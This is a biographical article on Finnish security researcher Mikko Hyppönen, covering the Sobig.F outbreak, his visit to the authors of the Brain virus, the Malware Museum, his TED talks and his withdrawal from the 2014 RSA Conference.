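# Mikko Hyppönen: his career from virus analyst to anti-drone research

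## His career at Data Fellows, F-Secure and WithSecure, 1991 to 2025

Mikko Hyppönen (born 1969) is a Finnish computer security researcher who worked for 34 years at one Helsinki company, which was called Data Fellows, then F-Secure and finally WithSecure. He became known for analysing computer viruses and explaining them to the public. In June 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Sensofusion, which builds anti-drone systems.

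Malware is software written to harm a computer or its user, or to spy on them. A virus is malware that copies itself by attaching to a program, a document or the start-up code of a disk. A worm spreads from computer to computer by itself, over a network or by e-mail. Journalists and Hyppönen often call both "viruses". Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine code, without the source code its author wrote. This work can produce a signature, a stored pattern that defenders use to recognise a known threat.

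### How he came to virus analysis

Hyppönen's mother started working with computers in 1966, three years before he was born, and he told Infosecurity Magazine in 2018 that she brought home punch cards for him and his brothers to play with. He got a Commodore 64 computer in 1984. Its games took so long to load that he taught himself assembly language to speed them up, according to MIT Technology Review's *Virus Hunter* (2005), and at 14 he was selling programs to magazines published on floppy disks.

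Data Fellows hired Hyppönen in 1991 as its sixth employee, while he was a student. His first job there was to build a database for a factory that made porcelain cups and plates, and the factory used it until about 2016. The company also ran courses on making backups, encrypting files and dealing with viruses, which then spread on floppy disks. People on the courses asked which anti-virus program they should buy, and Data Fellows had no good answer.

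Risto Siilasmaa, who ran the company, went looking for an anti-virus program. *Hyppönen, that Data Fellow* (Palfrey, 1994), a profile in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, describes how Data Fellows approached Fridrik Skulason, the author of F-Prot. Skulason kept charge of the DOS version, while Data Fellows wrote the Windows and OS/2 versions and distributed the product as F-Prot Professional. In *Antivirus champion* (Quainton, 2005), a magazine interview, Hyppönen leaves Skulason out and says "so we created our own".

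Data Fellows had a product to support, so someone there had to take viruses apart, which requires reading assembly language. A virus reaches the analyst as machine code, a string of numbers that the processor executes. Assembly language represents the same instructions as short words, one instruction to a line, so that a person can follow them. For example, a few lines might read the first sector of a disk, and the next few copy the virus into it. The analyst reads this listing to learn how the virus spreads, what damage it does and how to remove it, and to find a run of bytes that no ordinary program contains, which can serve as the signature. Running the virus and watching what happened would have been quicker, but Hyppönen told MIT Technology Review that the company could not spare a computer for it.

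He has told the story of his first virus several times, and the details vary. In the 2018 interview, the year is 1992 and he is the only person in the company who knows any assembly language. In Dark Reading's *Mikko's Malware Odyssey*, from 2012, he is "one of the few". iTnews' *Mikko Hypponen's 20 years of cyber crime fighting*, from 2011, dates the story to 13 September 1991, when colleagues gave him a virus of about 440 bytes because he knew Commodore assembly. He named it Omega. Palfrey's account, the oldest and least flattering, puts Omega's arrival in Finland in late 1990. In it, Hyppönen admits that he "knew practically nothing about PC assembly language" and had to learn it to study the virus. He also says that until then he "couldn't have cared less" about viruses.

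These versions conflict less than they seem to. The Commodore 64 and the PC had different processors with different instructions, so Hyppönen could have been the company's only assembly programmer and still a beginner on the PC. The date is harder to settle because the most exact one comes from an article written twenty years later. MIT Technology Review adds that he printed out nearly 40 pages of code and spent three days going through them line by line. But a 440-byte program comes to perhaps two hundred lines of assembly, which would fill only a few pages. Either the 40 pages were from another virus or the number was exaggerated.

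By the end of 1994 Hyppönen was technical support manager. He analysed viruses and coordinated support for customers abroad, and did little of the programming. He told Palfrey then that the virus problem would probably diminish, because more complicated computer systems would have so many other troubles. But ten years later he told Brown and Weinberg (2004), in *Security expert Q&A*, that worms now crossed the world in minutes, and said, "We can't handle it."

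The company grew a good deal, took the name F-Secure in 1999 and listed its shares in Helsinki that November. Hyppönen was in charge of larger and larger teams of analysts and concluded that he was not good at managing them. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he steered himself away from management, towards a position with "little official influence but tons of unofficial influence". He gave no date for the change, but it had probably begun by August 2003, when his colleague Katrin Tocheva was the team's manager, according to a Vanity Fair profile by Michael Shnayerson (2004). Hyppönen still directed the technical work during outbreaks.

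Outbreaks were frequent, and F-Secure had a single lab at the time, so when a worm appeared at three in the morning, the Helsinki staff got up. They put a bed in the lab. Hyppönen says he does not remember much of the summer of 2003.

### Sobig.F, August 2003

Shnayerson's profile describes one outbreak of that summer almost hour by hour, that of Sobig.F, the sixth in a series of e-mail worms. The first, in January 2003, arrived from the invented address big@boss.com, and its code directed infected computers to fetch more files from a single web page. Anti-virus companies persuaded the hosting service to close the page, which stopped the second stage. The worm's writers evidently learned from this. By the fifth version, Sobig.E, the downloaded program removed the worm to hide the infection, stole passwords, and left behind a hidden relay through which spammers could send mail.

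On 18 August someone opened an account at the internet provider EasyNews with a stolen credit card number and posted the sixth version to a pornography newsgroup. The e-mails that followed had subject lines such as "Re: Details" and an attachment with a name like your_details.pif. The program usually ran only when the recipient opened the attachment. CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* (2003), a notice from the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how it then copied itself into the Windows folder and added a registry entry so that it would start with the computer. It searched saved web pages, text files and address books for e-mail addresses, and mailed itself to them using its own mail engine. It also took the sender's name from the addresses it found, as F-Secure noted in its technical description, so the apparent sender usually had nothing to do with it.

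F-Secure put the number of infected e-mails at close to 100 million within four days. America Online stopped 11 million on the Wednesday and about twice as many on the Thursday, and at the peak one e-mail in 17 carried the worm. Hyppönen himself eventually received 19,000. He thought the worm's authors had made a mistake by having it send seven messages at a time to each address, because people who received so many began deleting them unread. Estimates of the cost are unreliable. Shnayerson quotes a London consultancy's figure of $14.6 billion, while a speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing put the cost at over $500 million.

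Ero Carrera, a member of the F-Secure team, showed Hyppönen the code at 9:20 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 August. The team released a signature in two hours and 33 minutes. Competitors also released signatures, and anyone who installed one was safe from infection. Everyone else could still be infected, and the code's second stage was still a threat.

By Thursday morning Hyppönen knew that every infected computer would try to download a program at 19:00 UTC on Friday, 22 August, which was ten in the evening in Helsinki. The computers would take the time from atomic clocks over the internet, so they would all start together. He did not know where the program would come from, because that part of the code was encrypted in several layers. F-Secure's analysts could usually break a worm's encryption in minutes, but this time Gergely Erdelyi, a Hungarian colleague, used another method. The worm had to decrypt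 the data before using them, so he ran it and halted it once it had done so. At about two in the afternoon he had a list of 20 internet addresses, most of them in the United States and Canada and the rest in South Korea.

By Friday the scheme was fairly clear, and F-Secure described it that day in *A Potentially Massive Internet Attack Starts on Friday* (2003). An infected computer would contact one of the 20 machines and identify itself with a secret eight-byte code. The machine would reply with a web address, and the infected computer would download and run the program there. F-Secure's staff tried this and got a useless address. Hyppönen guessed that the attackers would put in the real one seconds before the deadline, so that no one could study the program in advance. Closing a web page had worked in January, but it would not help this time, so someone had to cut off the 20 machines. They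 looked like ordinary home PCs with permanent connections, and the attackers had probably broken into them. Their owners used nearly 20 different internet providers.

F-Secure could not disconnect any of the 20 machines. Hyppönen did not call the providers, since he knew from experience that they would not drop a paying customer because "some company in Finland calls them and asks them". He called Finland's government-sponsored national response team, and by early Friday afternoon 11 of the machines were offline. The others were in North America, out of the Finnish team's reach, so he called the FBI. By then five more were offline. Microsoft joined the search at 19:28 Helsinki time, when three machines were left. At ten o'clock one was still responding, and hundreds of thousands of infected computers overloaded it by trying to connect at once.

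F-Secure posted a running commentary on its website. A reader copied it to a network operators' mailing list, and Segal (2003) preserves it in a reply. The entry for 19:00 UTC reads, "So the attack failed. Whoa." The company reported that it had tried to reach the last machine from three countries and never got through. According to Shnayerson, one of F-Secure's computers did eventually get through, but it received only the address of a sex site. In eWeek's *Feared Attack From SoBig Virus Fizzles*, Vincent Weafer of the American company Symantec gave a similar account of what the worm had found. Nobody ever learned what the worm's writers had meant to distribute.

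### Did his team "take down" the network?

Biographies of Hyppönen, such as Lifeboat Foundation's *Mikko H. Hyppönen*, regularly credit his team with taking down the Sobig.F worm's network. The wording goes back at least to a conference announcement by F-Secure (2005), which says he led the team that "took down the world-wide network used by the Sobig.F worm". In *Close Call*, its statement after the deadline, F-Secure had more cautiously claimed to have "helped to shut down" the servers, and it shared the credit with internet providers, response teams around the world, the FBI and Microsoft.

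Other reports from those days credit different parties and give different counts. Datamation reported that the FBI shut down 18 servers, while the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that internet providers shut down at least 17. SANS's *NewsBites* (2003), a security newsletter, cited figures ranging from 16 to all 20. The most careful count is in Virus Bulletin's *Watching and waiting for Sobig* (2003), published four days later: 19 of the 20 machines were offline, reportedly with help from the FBI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and there was no sign that the worm had reached the last one. F-Secure counted 18 disconnected and one unreachable, "perhaps turned off", so the two counts probably differ only in how they class that one machine. The worm's second scheduled attempt, on Sunday, also failed. Four of the machines came back online shortly before it, but none of them responded to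 the eight-byte code.

"Took down" is too strong. F-Secure's team decrypted the list, alerted people who could act on it, and wrote a tool that showed which machines were still responding. That was a large part of the work, and the cleverest step was Erdelyi's, but other people took the machines offline. "Network" is also misleading, because the infected computers were still there. Shnayerson gives their number as 145,264 on the Saturday and 98,205 on the Sunday, and the worm kept mailing itself until 10 September, the expiry date built into it.

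Some people also criticised F-Secure's handling of the list of addresses. Nineteen minutes after the deadline, Florian Weimer (2003) complained on Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, that anti-virus companies had known 18 of the 20 addresses since Tuesday. He asked why F-Secure had not published them so that people could filter the traffic on their own networks. Randy Neals (2003), who worked for a network operator, had made much the same complaint on the operators' mailing list a few minutes before the deadline.

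Weimer offered no evidence for the Tuesday date, and according to Shnayerson's chronology F-Secure broke the encryption on Thursday. They could both be right if another company broke it first. Weimer had a better case on publication. F-Secure's Friday warning included neither the addresses nor the port number the worm used, and an operator who knew either could have blocked the traffic at once without waiting for strangers' computers to go offline. Other sources released the information that day. X-Force, another security team, circulated the addresses some hours before the deadline and advised blocking them, according to a message from Mitchell (2003) in *Sobig.f surprise attack today*. CERT/CC's notice listed all 20 addresses and the port. A possible reason for withholding the addresses is that they belonged to home computers that intruders had already broken into, and a public list would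 have pointed others to them. F-Secure did not give that reason in either of its statements.

### The lab's blog and Stuxnet

In 2004 Hyppönen started a company blog, *News from the Lab*, where the analysts reported on new malware in short, informal entries as they found it. In May 2005 he used it to show off the company's new laboratory, which had its own floor, a bullet-proof glass door and a command centre with live displays of virus activity around the world (F-Secure, *News from the Lab*, 2005). The lab that Shnayerson had visited in 2003 was a windowless room of unprotected computers, left online as bait. People in eight countries had reported Commwarrior, an early mobile phone worm, according to a running count on the same page of the blog.

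When Infosecurity Magazine asked Hyppönen in 2018 for his proudest achievements, he first mentioned the summer of 2010 and Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems and did substantial damage to Iran's nuclear programme. He recalled that it was abnormally large and exploited flaws for which no patch yet existed. Analysts at rival companies shared their findings and decoded it piece by piece over weeks and months. They came to believe that the worm had cost millions of euros and that only a government could plausibly have built it. Hyppönen says "we found Stuxnet", crediting "my team" together with teams at other companies, and does not single out a discovery of his own. Schneier, in *Free Cybersecurity MOOC from F-Secure and the University of Helsinki*, mentions that Hyppönen later tried to explain why anti-virus companies had initially failed to catch Stuxnet.

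### His titles, and the split of 2022

Hyppönen was "Manager of Anti-Virus Research" in F-Secure's *Wrap-Up of the Data Security Year* (2000), from that December, and "Director of Anti-Virus Research" in the company's Sobig.F warning of August 2003. He was still director on 8 March 2005, when Naraine (2005) quoted him on Commwarrior in *Phone Virus Threat Emerges for Symbian Devices*. These titles contradict some summaries of his career, which make him chief research officer for all 34 years. They also contradict SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones*, which gives 25 years in that role, counting roughly from the company's change of name in 1999.

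The earliest dated use of his later title, chief research officer, is in HITB's *Computer virus writers at war, security firm says*, a news story from 17 August 2005. The story shares a quotation with F-Secure's statement *Major Botwar Increases in Scale and Force*, which also gives him that title and describes rival gangs whose worms were removing each other's from infected computers. He was therefore promoted between March and August 2005, and he held the title at F-Secure and its successor for about twenty years. The iTnews article of 2011 calls him chief technology officer, which looks like a mistake, since Dark Reading calls him chief research officer a year later.

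Dark Reading describes the job as planning F-Secure's future research and predicting the attacks of the next year or two. By 2018 he was spending half his time on keynote speeches and meetings.

F-Secure split in 2022. The part that served business customers took the name WithSecure, and the consumer part remained F-Secure. Hyppönen was chief research officer of WithSecure and principal research advisor to F-Secure. He left WithSecure in 2025 to become chief research officer of Sensofusion.

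## The search for the authors of the Brain virus, and the Malware Museum

Brain is a virus that spread on floppy disks in the late 1980s, and its code contained the names of the two brothers who wrote it. In 2011 Hyppönen, then F-Secure's chief research officer, flew to Pakistan to meet them, and the company made a short film of the visit. In 2016 he and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, put a collection of old viruses online as the Malware Museum.

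### How Brain worked

A floppy disk stores data in small blocks called sectors, and the first, the boot sector, holds a short program. A 1980s PC that started with a disk in the drive copied this program into memory and ran it before anything else. Normally the program loaded the operating system, usually Microsoft's DOS. On a disk that held only data, it displayed a message asking for a disk with an operating system. The PC did not check where the program came from, so anyone who could write to the boot sector could get their own code to run first.

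Highland (1997) took Brain's code apart and describes in *A History Of Computer Viruses* how it infected a disk. The virus was too long for one sector, so it looked for six free sectors in a row, copied the original boot sector and most of its own code into them, and marked them as damaged so that DOS would not use them. It then wrote its opening part over the boot sector and changed the disk's label to "(c) Brain".

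When someone started a computer with that disk, the opening part loaded the rest of the virus and moved all of it to the top of memory. Programs on a PC read disks by calling a built-in routine, which they find through a table of addresses. Brain put its own address in the table, so every such call reached the virus first. The virus then ran the original boot sector, and the computer started as usual. After that, whenever a program read a floppy disk, the virus checked for its own marker near the start of the boot sector and infected the disk if the marker was missing. Starting up with an infected data disk had the same effect, because the virus loaded into memory before the message asking for another disk appeared.

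Intercepting the calls also hid the virus. If a user inspected the boot sector while Brain was in memory, the virus returned the saved original. In *Chapter 7 (c) Brain*, part of a history of computer viruses, Robert Slade calls it the first "stealth" virus for this reason.

Brain infected only 360-kilobyte floppy disks, never hard disks. Its creators had not designed it to destroy anything, but on a nearly full disk it could overwrite sectors that were in use, and some people lost files that way. The press made the virus sound worse than it was. Highland says The New York Times misquoted him, which started a story that Brain demanded a ransom. In September 1988, TIME's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* blamed the virus for scrambling a reporter's disk at a newspaper in Providence, Rhode Island. But the newspaper's systems engineer spent several days on the code and concluded that Brain had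 not caused the loss, according to Bhattarai's *How Two Pakistani Brothers Created the World's First PC Virus* (2021).

The usual estimate of Brain's spread has also changed in the retelling. A companion article, TIME's *You Must Be Punished*, put it at 100,000 or more floppy disks. TRT World's *The making of the first computer virus* (2019) put it at more than 100,000 computers. Disks are the better unit, because switching a computer off removed Brain from it.

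### What it was first at, and whose names it carried

Brain is probably the first virus for the IBM PC and its operating system, DOS, to spread outside a laboratory. It was not the first computer virus. Richard Skrenta, a 15-year-old American, wrote Elk Cloner for the Apple II in 1982, and it spread on the game disks he lent to friends. Fred Cohen, a student in California, demonstrated experimental viruses from 1983. Some of the confusion comes from the term "PC", which can mean any personal computer or only IBM's machines and copies of them. May, in *Electronic Pathogens*, uses the wider meaning and calls Elk Cloner the first PC virus. F-Secure used the narrower one. Dark Reading called Brain the first computer virus. It also said Hyppönen analysed Brain in 1986, when he was a teenager, five years before he joined Data Fellows.

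Brain's release date is less certain than the anniversary suggested. WeLiveSecurity (2017) gives 19 January 1986, but the text in the virus contains only the year, and one of its authors later said he first released it that autumn.

That text begins "Welcome to the Dungeon" and gives the names Basit and Amjad, the firm Brain Computer Services, an address in the Allama Iqbal Town district of Lahore and three telephone numbers. It ends with a warning about the virus and the words "Contact us for vaccination". According to Highland, users could read the text only by starting the computer from a clean disk and examining the boot sector with a special utility. WeLiveSecurity wrongly describes it as a message that popped up on users' screens.

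Writing a virus was not a crime in 1986, so the brothers had little reason to hide. Being found could also bring in work, since Amjad repaired computers for a living. TIME reported that he wanted the virus to force people to come to him for repairs, which is consistent with the offer of vaccination.

Names in a virus do not prove who wrote it. Slade pointed out that the most common version of Brain lacked the address, and that anyone could have written the address over other text. Highland himself changed the message to make custom versions for his lectures. But the brothers admitted to TIME in 1988 that they had written Brain, and have repeated the admission since, which removes most of the reason for Slade's doubt.

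### The visit to Lahore

Early in 2011 F-Secure's public relations staff told Hyppönen that the first PC virus was turning 25 and suggested a campaign about computer security. He recalled on a podcast by Cybereason, an American security company, that he found the idea boring and offered to go and find the authors instead. On 24 January he announced the trip in a company blog post, *What would you ask from the creators of the very first PC virus?* (2011), and invited readers to send questions.

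Three days before Hyppönen was due to arrive in Lahore, there were riots in the city after a CIA agent had shot two Pakistanis. He went anyway, flying through Doha, and took a taxi to the address in the boot sector. He knocked, and Basit and Amjad Farooq Alvi opened the door. He told Infosecurity Magazine that they still lived there, but on the podcast he called it their office, which is more likely because the virus contained their business address.

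They talked for a day. Hyppönen gave the brothers a 5¼-inch floppy disk infected with Brain that he had once used to study the virus, and said he was "bringing it back home". Their company was now called Brain Telecommunication and provided internet access in the city. They had started one of Pakistan's first internet providers in the 1990s with their elder brother Shahid.

F-Secure released a ten-minute film of the visit in March. In *Thanks For Help with the Brain Video* (2011), Hyppönen credited 30 readers for their suggestions, though the film did not include all of their questions. He later told the story in his first TED talk.

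Finding the brothers did not take much detective work, although biographical articles often say that Hyppönen "tracked down" the pair. TIME's reporters had interviewed them in Lahore in 1988, and they had never moved their business. The method was not new either. Fridrik Skulason, who wrote F-Prot, had used text in the code years earlier to find the writer of Den Zuk, a virus that replaced Brain on the disks it found. He recognised a string in it as an amateur radio call sign, looked it up in a directory and wrote to its owner, an Indonesian student, who admitted writing the virus. Hyppönen's visit did produce the brothers' first video interview about Brain, according to Help Net Security's *Brain*.

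### Why the brothers wrote it

The brothers have given several explanations for the virus, which have become more innocent over the years. In 1988 they told TIME that Amjad's customers in Lahore had been copying software he wrote, and that he wanted a way to catch them. But the brothers were also selling illegal copies of American programs such as Lotus 1-2-3 and WordStar for as little as $1.50 each. They sold clean disks to Pakistanis and infected ones to foreigners. When the reporters asked why, Basit answered, "Because you are pirating. You must be punished." The brothers said they had stopped in 1987.

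In the 2011 film, Amjad says they were curious whether DOS could run two programs at once, how secure it was, and how far floppy disks travelled. He gave BuzzFeed News a similar account and added that in the autumn of 1986 he had left an infected disk at a hospital in Quetta, 600 miles from Lahore, so that he would know if anyone stole his program from there. He told TRT World that the program managed patients' records and that the organisation that had ordered it was paying him very little.

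Hyppönen gives yet another account, in which the brothers were used to mainframes, large shared computers on which each user had to log in. They were horrified that the IBM PC had no such protection, so they wrote a virus to demonstrate the problem.

Hyppönen's version has the weakest support. TRT World's long profile of Amjad describes a Sinclair home computer that he assembled from a kit and then a repair shop in his father's clinic, but it mentions no mainframes. Basit was about 17 when he and Amjad wrote Brain. In the film, Amjad says only that they explored the security of DOS and realised that such a thing was possible. Brain also didn't display its message on the screen, so it was a poor way to warn anyone.

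Brain's code does not fit the explanation that it was copy protection. The virus infected any suitable floppy disk, whatever was on it, so it could not single out pirated copies. Slade adds that someone who bought a disk from the shop was more likely to get the virus than someone who copied the program elsewhere. Mental Floss' *How Two Pakistani Brothers Created the First PC Virus* quotes a claim that a "counter" in the program could keep track of every copy. The only counter in Highland's description counts disk accesses, apparently to keep the virus from slowing the drive too much. Still, the telephone numbers could have helped track disks crudely, since a call from Miami showed that a disk had reached the city.

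The evidence best supports the explanation that the virus was an experiment. Amjad has said so repeatedly, and the code did little except stay in memory, hide and copy itself. Bill Kenny, a programmer who helped Highland with the analysis, thought it looked like a "look at what I can do!!" statement. TIME's report is the better evidence of how the virus got out, because it is the closest in time to the events and Basit was admitting to something discreditable. Two years of selling infected disks to American travellers is also a better explanation than one disk in Quetta for how Brain had reached the University of Delaware by October 1987.

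The film seems to have avoided the subject of the infected bootlegs. Virus Bulletin's *Taking Brain home* (2011) describes the film's subjects as "very decent businessmen" without malicious intentions, who disapproved of what malware had since become. Neither that review nor Help Net Security's summary mentions the bootlegs, and Hyppönen leaves them out when he retells the visit. Information about them was easy to find, since TIME's *Happy Birthday, Jerk* reprinted the passage for the same anniversary. F-Secure wanted to publicise computer security, and its hosts had agreed to appear on camera, so it had little reason to ask whether they had infected their customers on purpose.

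### The Malware Museum

Hyppönen had collected viruses since 1991, many of them on their original floppy disks. He said on the Cybereason podcast that he still had his files from the 1990s because he had never changed employers. By 2016 the Internet Archive had a DOS emulator, a program that imitates an old PC inside a web browser. According to Meyer (2016), in *Nostalgic For Old Viruses?*, this let Hyppönen exhibit the collection, and the Malware Museum opened on 5 February.

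The Malware Museum started with 78 viruses, according to F-Secure's *Step back in time to when hackers were just having fun*. The Christian Science Monitor's *MS-DOS computer viruses live on in the Internet Archive's Malware Museum* reports that most came from Hyppönen and that Jason Scott, the Internet Archive's software curator, gathered the others. When a visitor clicks on a virus, an emulator starts and the virus shows its animation or message.

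Visitors can run the viruses safely because the emulator separates them from the visitor's own computer and because the viruses can no longer write to a disk. In a comment on *The Malware Museum* (2016), a post on DSHR's Blog, Scott explained that all the writing routines had been removed, so the exhibits could not infect even a real DOS machine. He had considered including live viruses but decided against it. Hyppönen has said that visitors run "the actual original programs", which is true of what appears on the screen but not of all the code. *The Malware Museum* adds that the viruses' age also makes them safer, because they date from before computers were networked. A more recent virus might use the emulated machine to attack other people's computers.

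More than 100,000 people visited the Malware Museum in its first four days, according to BBC News' *Thousands flock to 'malware museum'*. Hyppönen's favourite exhibit is Casino. The original malware overwrote a crucial part of the disk's file system, kept a copy from which it could restore the victim's files, and offered a slot machine game with five tries. If the victim won, it restored the files. Otherwise, it displayed an insult and the victim lost everything. Hyppönen told BBC News that the advice at the time was to play, because few people had backups and the files would otherwise be lost. The museum's version still runs the game but puts no files at risk.

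Other exhibits include Ambulance, which sends an ambulance made of text characters across the screen with a siren, and Q Walker, in which an old man walks past. Such displays affected how analysts named viruses. Hyppönen and his colleagues avoided the names that virus writers wanted, to deny them credit, but used a name if the virus displayed it on the screen, because victims would use it.

In November 2024 his employer opened a physical museum in Helsinki, the Museum of Malware Art, with Hyppönen as curator (WithSecure, 2024). It mostly shows new art about malware, such as an installation inspired by the ILOVEYOU e-mail worm. Lux Helsinki's *Museum of Malware Art* credits one piece, *Virus Archive*, to Hyppönen and his collaborator danooct1.

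The Brain film and the online museum preserve evidence of a time when hobbyists wrote viruses and often wanted people to notice them. Hyppönen told BBC News, "I only chose interesting viruses," so the museum cannot show how many viruses displayed anything. Brain displayed only a changed disk label. He told Meyer that the old viruses were the work of bored teenage boys who were not trying to make money. Amjad, however, was about 24 and put his shop's telephone numbers in his virus. Malware authors rarely sign their work now. Hyppönen says that, apart from ransom notes, text inside malware is now usually a mistake, such as a file path from the author's computer.

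## TED talks, public positions and honours

Hyppönen reached an audience outside the security industry mainly through three talks that TED, an American non-profit organisation, published online. He gave the first at a TED conference in 2011 and the other two at TEDxBrussels, a local event licensed by TED. The first talk was about online criminals, and the last was about the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two months after the last talk, he withdrew from one of the security industry's largest conferences.

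### Three TED talks, 2011 to 2013

Hyppönen opened *Fighting viruses, defending the net* (2011), his talk in Edinburgh that July, with the Brain disk and his trip to Lahore. He then ran a few old viruses on stage, including Centipede, which sent a centipede across the screen, so its victims knew at once that they had a virus. His main claim was that organised criminals had since replaced the hobbyists and wanted their victims to notice nothing. A keylogger, for instance, silently records everything a person types, including the credit card details they enter in an online shop. A virus writer who had no use for the computers he infected could sell them to a website in Moscow called GangstaBucks. There was a lot of money in this. US officials had just frozen a fugitive's Swiss bank account holding $14.9 million.

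His best example was an image file that took over a Windows computer when someone viewed it. Its author had hidden the attack code by combining every byte with the number 97, using an operation called XOR. Repeating the operation restores the original, so Hyppönen could decrypt the code on stage. It contained the web address of a program that would give the attacker control of the computer, and an unused string, O600KO78RUS. A Google search for the string found no matches. A Russian colleague pointed out that RUS could mean Russia, and 78 is the code for St Petersburg on number plates. After a long search they found the blog of a St Petersburg man in his early twenties, who had posted pictures of a crash in his Mercedes, which had the number plate O600KO78RUS.

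The match ties the car to the code but does not prove that the driver wrote it. The names in Brain were not proof by themselves either. Hyppönen did not report an arrest. He said most investigations never get that far, and that local police often do not act even when somebody identifies a suspect.

He therefore asked for more international police work, and for someone to offer legitimate opportunities to people who had the skills for online crime but had not yet turned to it. In American Rhetoric's transcript, *Fighting Viruses, Defending the Internet* (2011), he calls the search for the people behind attacks "much more important" than running anti-virus programs. In an excerpt he posted on F-Secure's website, he went further and said that all the anti-virus programs and firewalls in the world "wouldn't make a difference". That is a surprising claim for an anti-virus company to publish, and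 it is too strong. During the Sobig.F outbreak, a signature protected anyone who installed it, although nobody caught the people who wrote the virus.

Later in 2011 he gave the talk *Three types of online attack* in Brussels. He divided attackers into criminals who want money, activists such as the group Anonymous who want to protest, and governments. He mainly argued that Western governments had begun using technology against their own citizens. East Germany had required typewriter owners to register a sample of their machine's type, and he compared this with the way modern colour laser printers mark every page with a pattern of faint yellow dots that identifies the printer.

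The strongest case in the talk is DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to Gmail, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached Gmail. Someone broke into DigiNotar and issued false certificates. A government that held one and controlled the local network could pose as Gmail, read the messages and pass them on without triggering a browser warning. Hyppönen said that Iranian dissidents used Gmail because they trusted it more than local services. When he asked a leader of the Dutch government's team whether people might have died because of the break-in, the official said it was plausible. The official did not confirm any deaths, and Hyppönen did not identify a victim.

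In the talk, Hyppönen asked people to stop saying that they had nothing to hide, and to consider whether they would trust whatever government they might have in 50 years. "Any right we give away, we give away for good," he said, as worded in the talk's English description. He also rejected the usual choice between privacy and security and said the question was one of freedom against control. He repeated this three years later in GBH's *Protecting Privacy in the Digital Age* (2014), where he said that "control is the keyword".

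Hyppönen gave the talk *How the NSA betrayed the world's trust* in October 2013, four months after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden began leaking secret documents. He argued that the NSA was monitoring foreigners whether or not it suspected them of anything, and pointed out that 96 percent of the world's people are foreigners to the United States. He objected to agencies collecting data about people they knew to be innocent and keeping it for decades, but not to the police tapping a murder suspect's phone.

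Much of the talk, which VoiceTube has in transcript, answers four defences of the surveillance:

- Some people said that everyone had known about it already. Hyppönen replied that they had feared it but had not known. Nobody outside had heard of PRISM, a programme for collecting data from American internet companies.
- Others said that all countries spy. He took Sweden as his example, because its intelligence agency may also intercept foreign traffic that crosses the country. Every Swedish business leader uses American software and online services every day, he said, and the number of American leaders who use Swedish ones is zero.
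- The NSA's defenders also said that it was fighting terrorism. He doubted that it was looking for terrorists in the European Parliament, whose e-mail it had read.
- To people who had nothing to hide, he said that he now knew not to trust them with a secret.

The Swedish example is the best of these. "Zero" may be an exaggeration, but the argument holds as long as the imbalance was large, and it was. Hyppönen also objected to less spying than the talk's title suggests. The following February, he told reporters that he had "no problem" with the NSA listening to the German chancellor's phone calls, because foreign leaders are legitimate targets, according to TechNewsWorld's *F-Secure's Hypponen*.

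Hyppönen asked Europeans to move away from American systems. No single country could replace them, so he wanted countries to work together to build open-source systems, whose code anyone can read. He had made the same case that month at a Linux conference in Edinburgh, according to the Linux Foundation's *Mikko Hypponen*. Open code makes a back door harder to hide, but only if someone competent looks. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for about two years in OpenSSL, an open-source program that many websites relied on for encryption.

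The first talk had more than 100,000 views within 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Mikko Hypponen's brilliant TED talk on fighting online crime*. In April 2024 TED's website showed 1,956,736 views for it and 1,780,391 for the NSA talk. An undated copy of the page for the other Brussels talk shows 1,057,532 views. His biographies give different audience figures for his TED talk, mainly because they date from different years. The figure is "almost a million people" in BBVA OpenMind's *Mikko Hypponen* and 2 million in SC Media's later *Mikko Hypponen*. Both treat views as viewers, although one person can watch a talk twice.

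### The withdrawal from the RSA Conference

RSA was an American company that sold encryption tools and lent its name to the RSA Conference, held every year in San Francisco. On 20 December 2013 Reuters reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in return for making a particular random number generator the default in BSafe, its toolkit for software developers. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. The report, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), cited two sources familiar with the contract.

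Encryption programs make their secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed constants. Whoever chose the constants could keep a secret number that linked them, use it to calculate the generator's internal state from a little of its output, and then predict all later output. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007. Snowden's documents later indicated that the NSA had created the flaw on purpose.

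Hyppönen (2013), in *An Open Letter to the Chiefs of EMC and RSA*, cancelled his talk "Governments as Malware Authors", planned for RSA's conference the following February. He had spoken eight times at conferences run by RSA, which EMC owned. He wrote that he did not expect other speakers to cancel, since most of them were American: "why would they care about surveillance that's not targeted at them". Others did so within three weeks, and by 14 January twelve speakers had withdrawn, including people from Google and two American civil liberties groups.

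His own withdrawal was incomplete at first. On 7 January, Rich (2014) pointed out in *Mikko Hypponen Still Speaking at the RSA Conference* that Hyppönen was still on the programme for a panel. Hyppönen cancelled that too the next day. He said he had not wanted to punish the Federal Trade Commission, which was involved in the panel, but that taking part in half the event sent "mixed messages". He added that he did not want to present himself as the leader of a boycott.

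RSA had answered Reuters the day before his letter. It "categorically" denied having a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products and said it had never intended to weaken them. RSA said it made the generator the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and that customers could always choose another. It said that when doubts arose in 2007, it relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body that had approved the generator. RSA told customers to stop using the generator when NIST gave the same advice in September 2013.

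Cluley, in *RSA attempts (and fails) to refute claims it helped NSA weaken encryption*, pointed out that Reuters had not alleged this. Reuters had reported a payment for making the generator the default, which RSA did not deny. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, accepted that RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it signed. The most damaging point against RSA, whatever anyone knew in 2004, is that it kept the generator as the default for six years after the warning. Relying on NIST does not explain this, because NIST never told anyone to make the generator the default.

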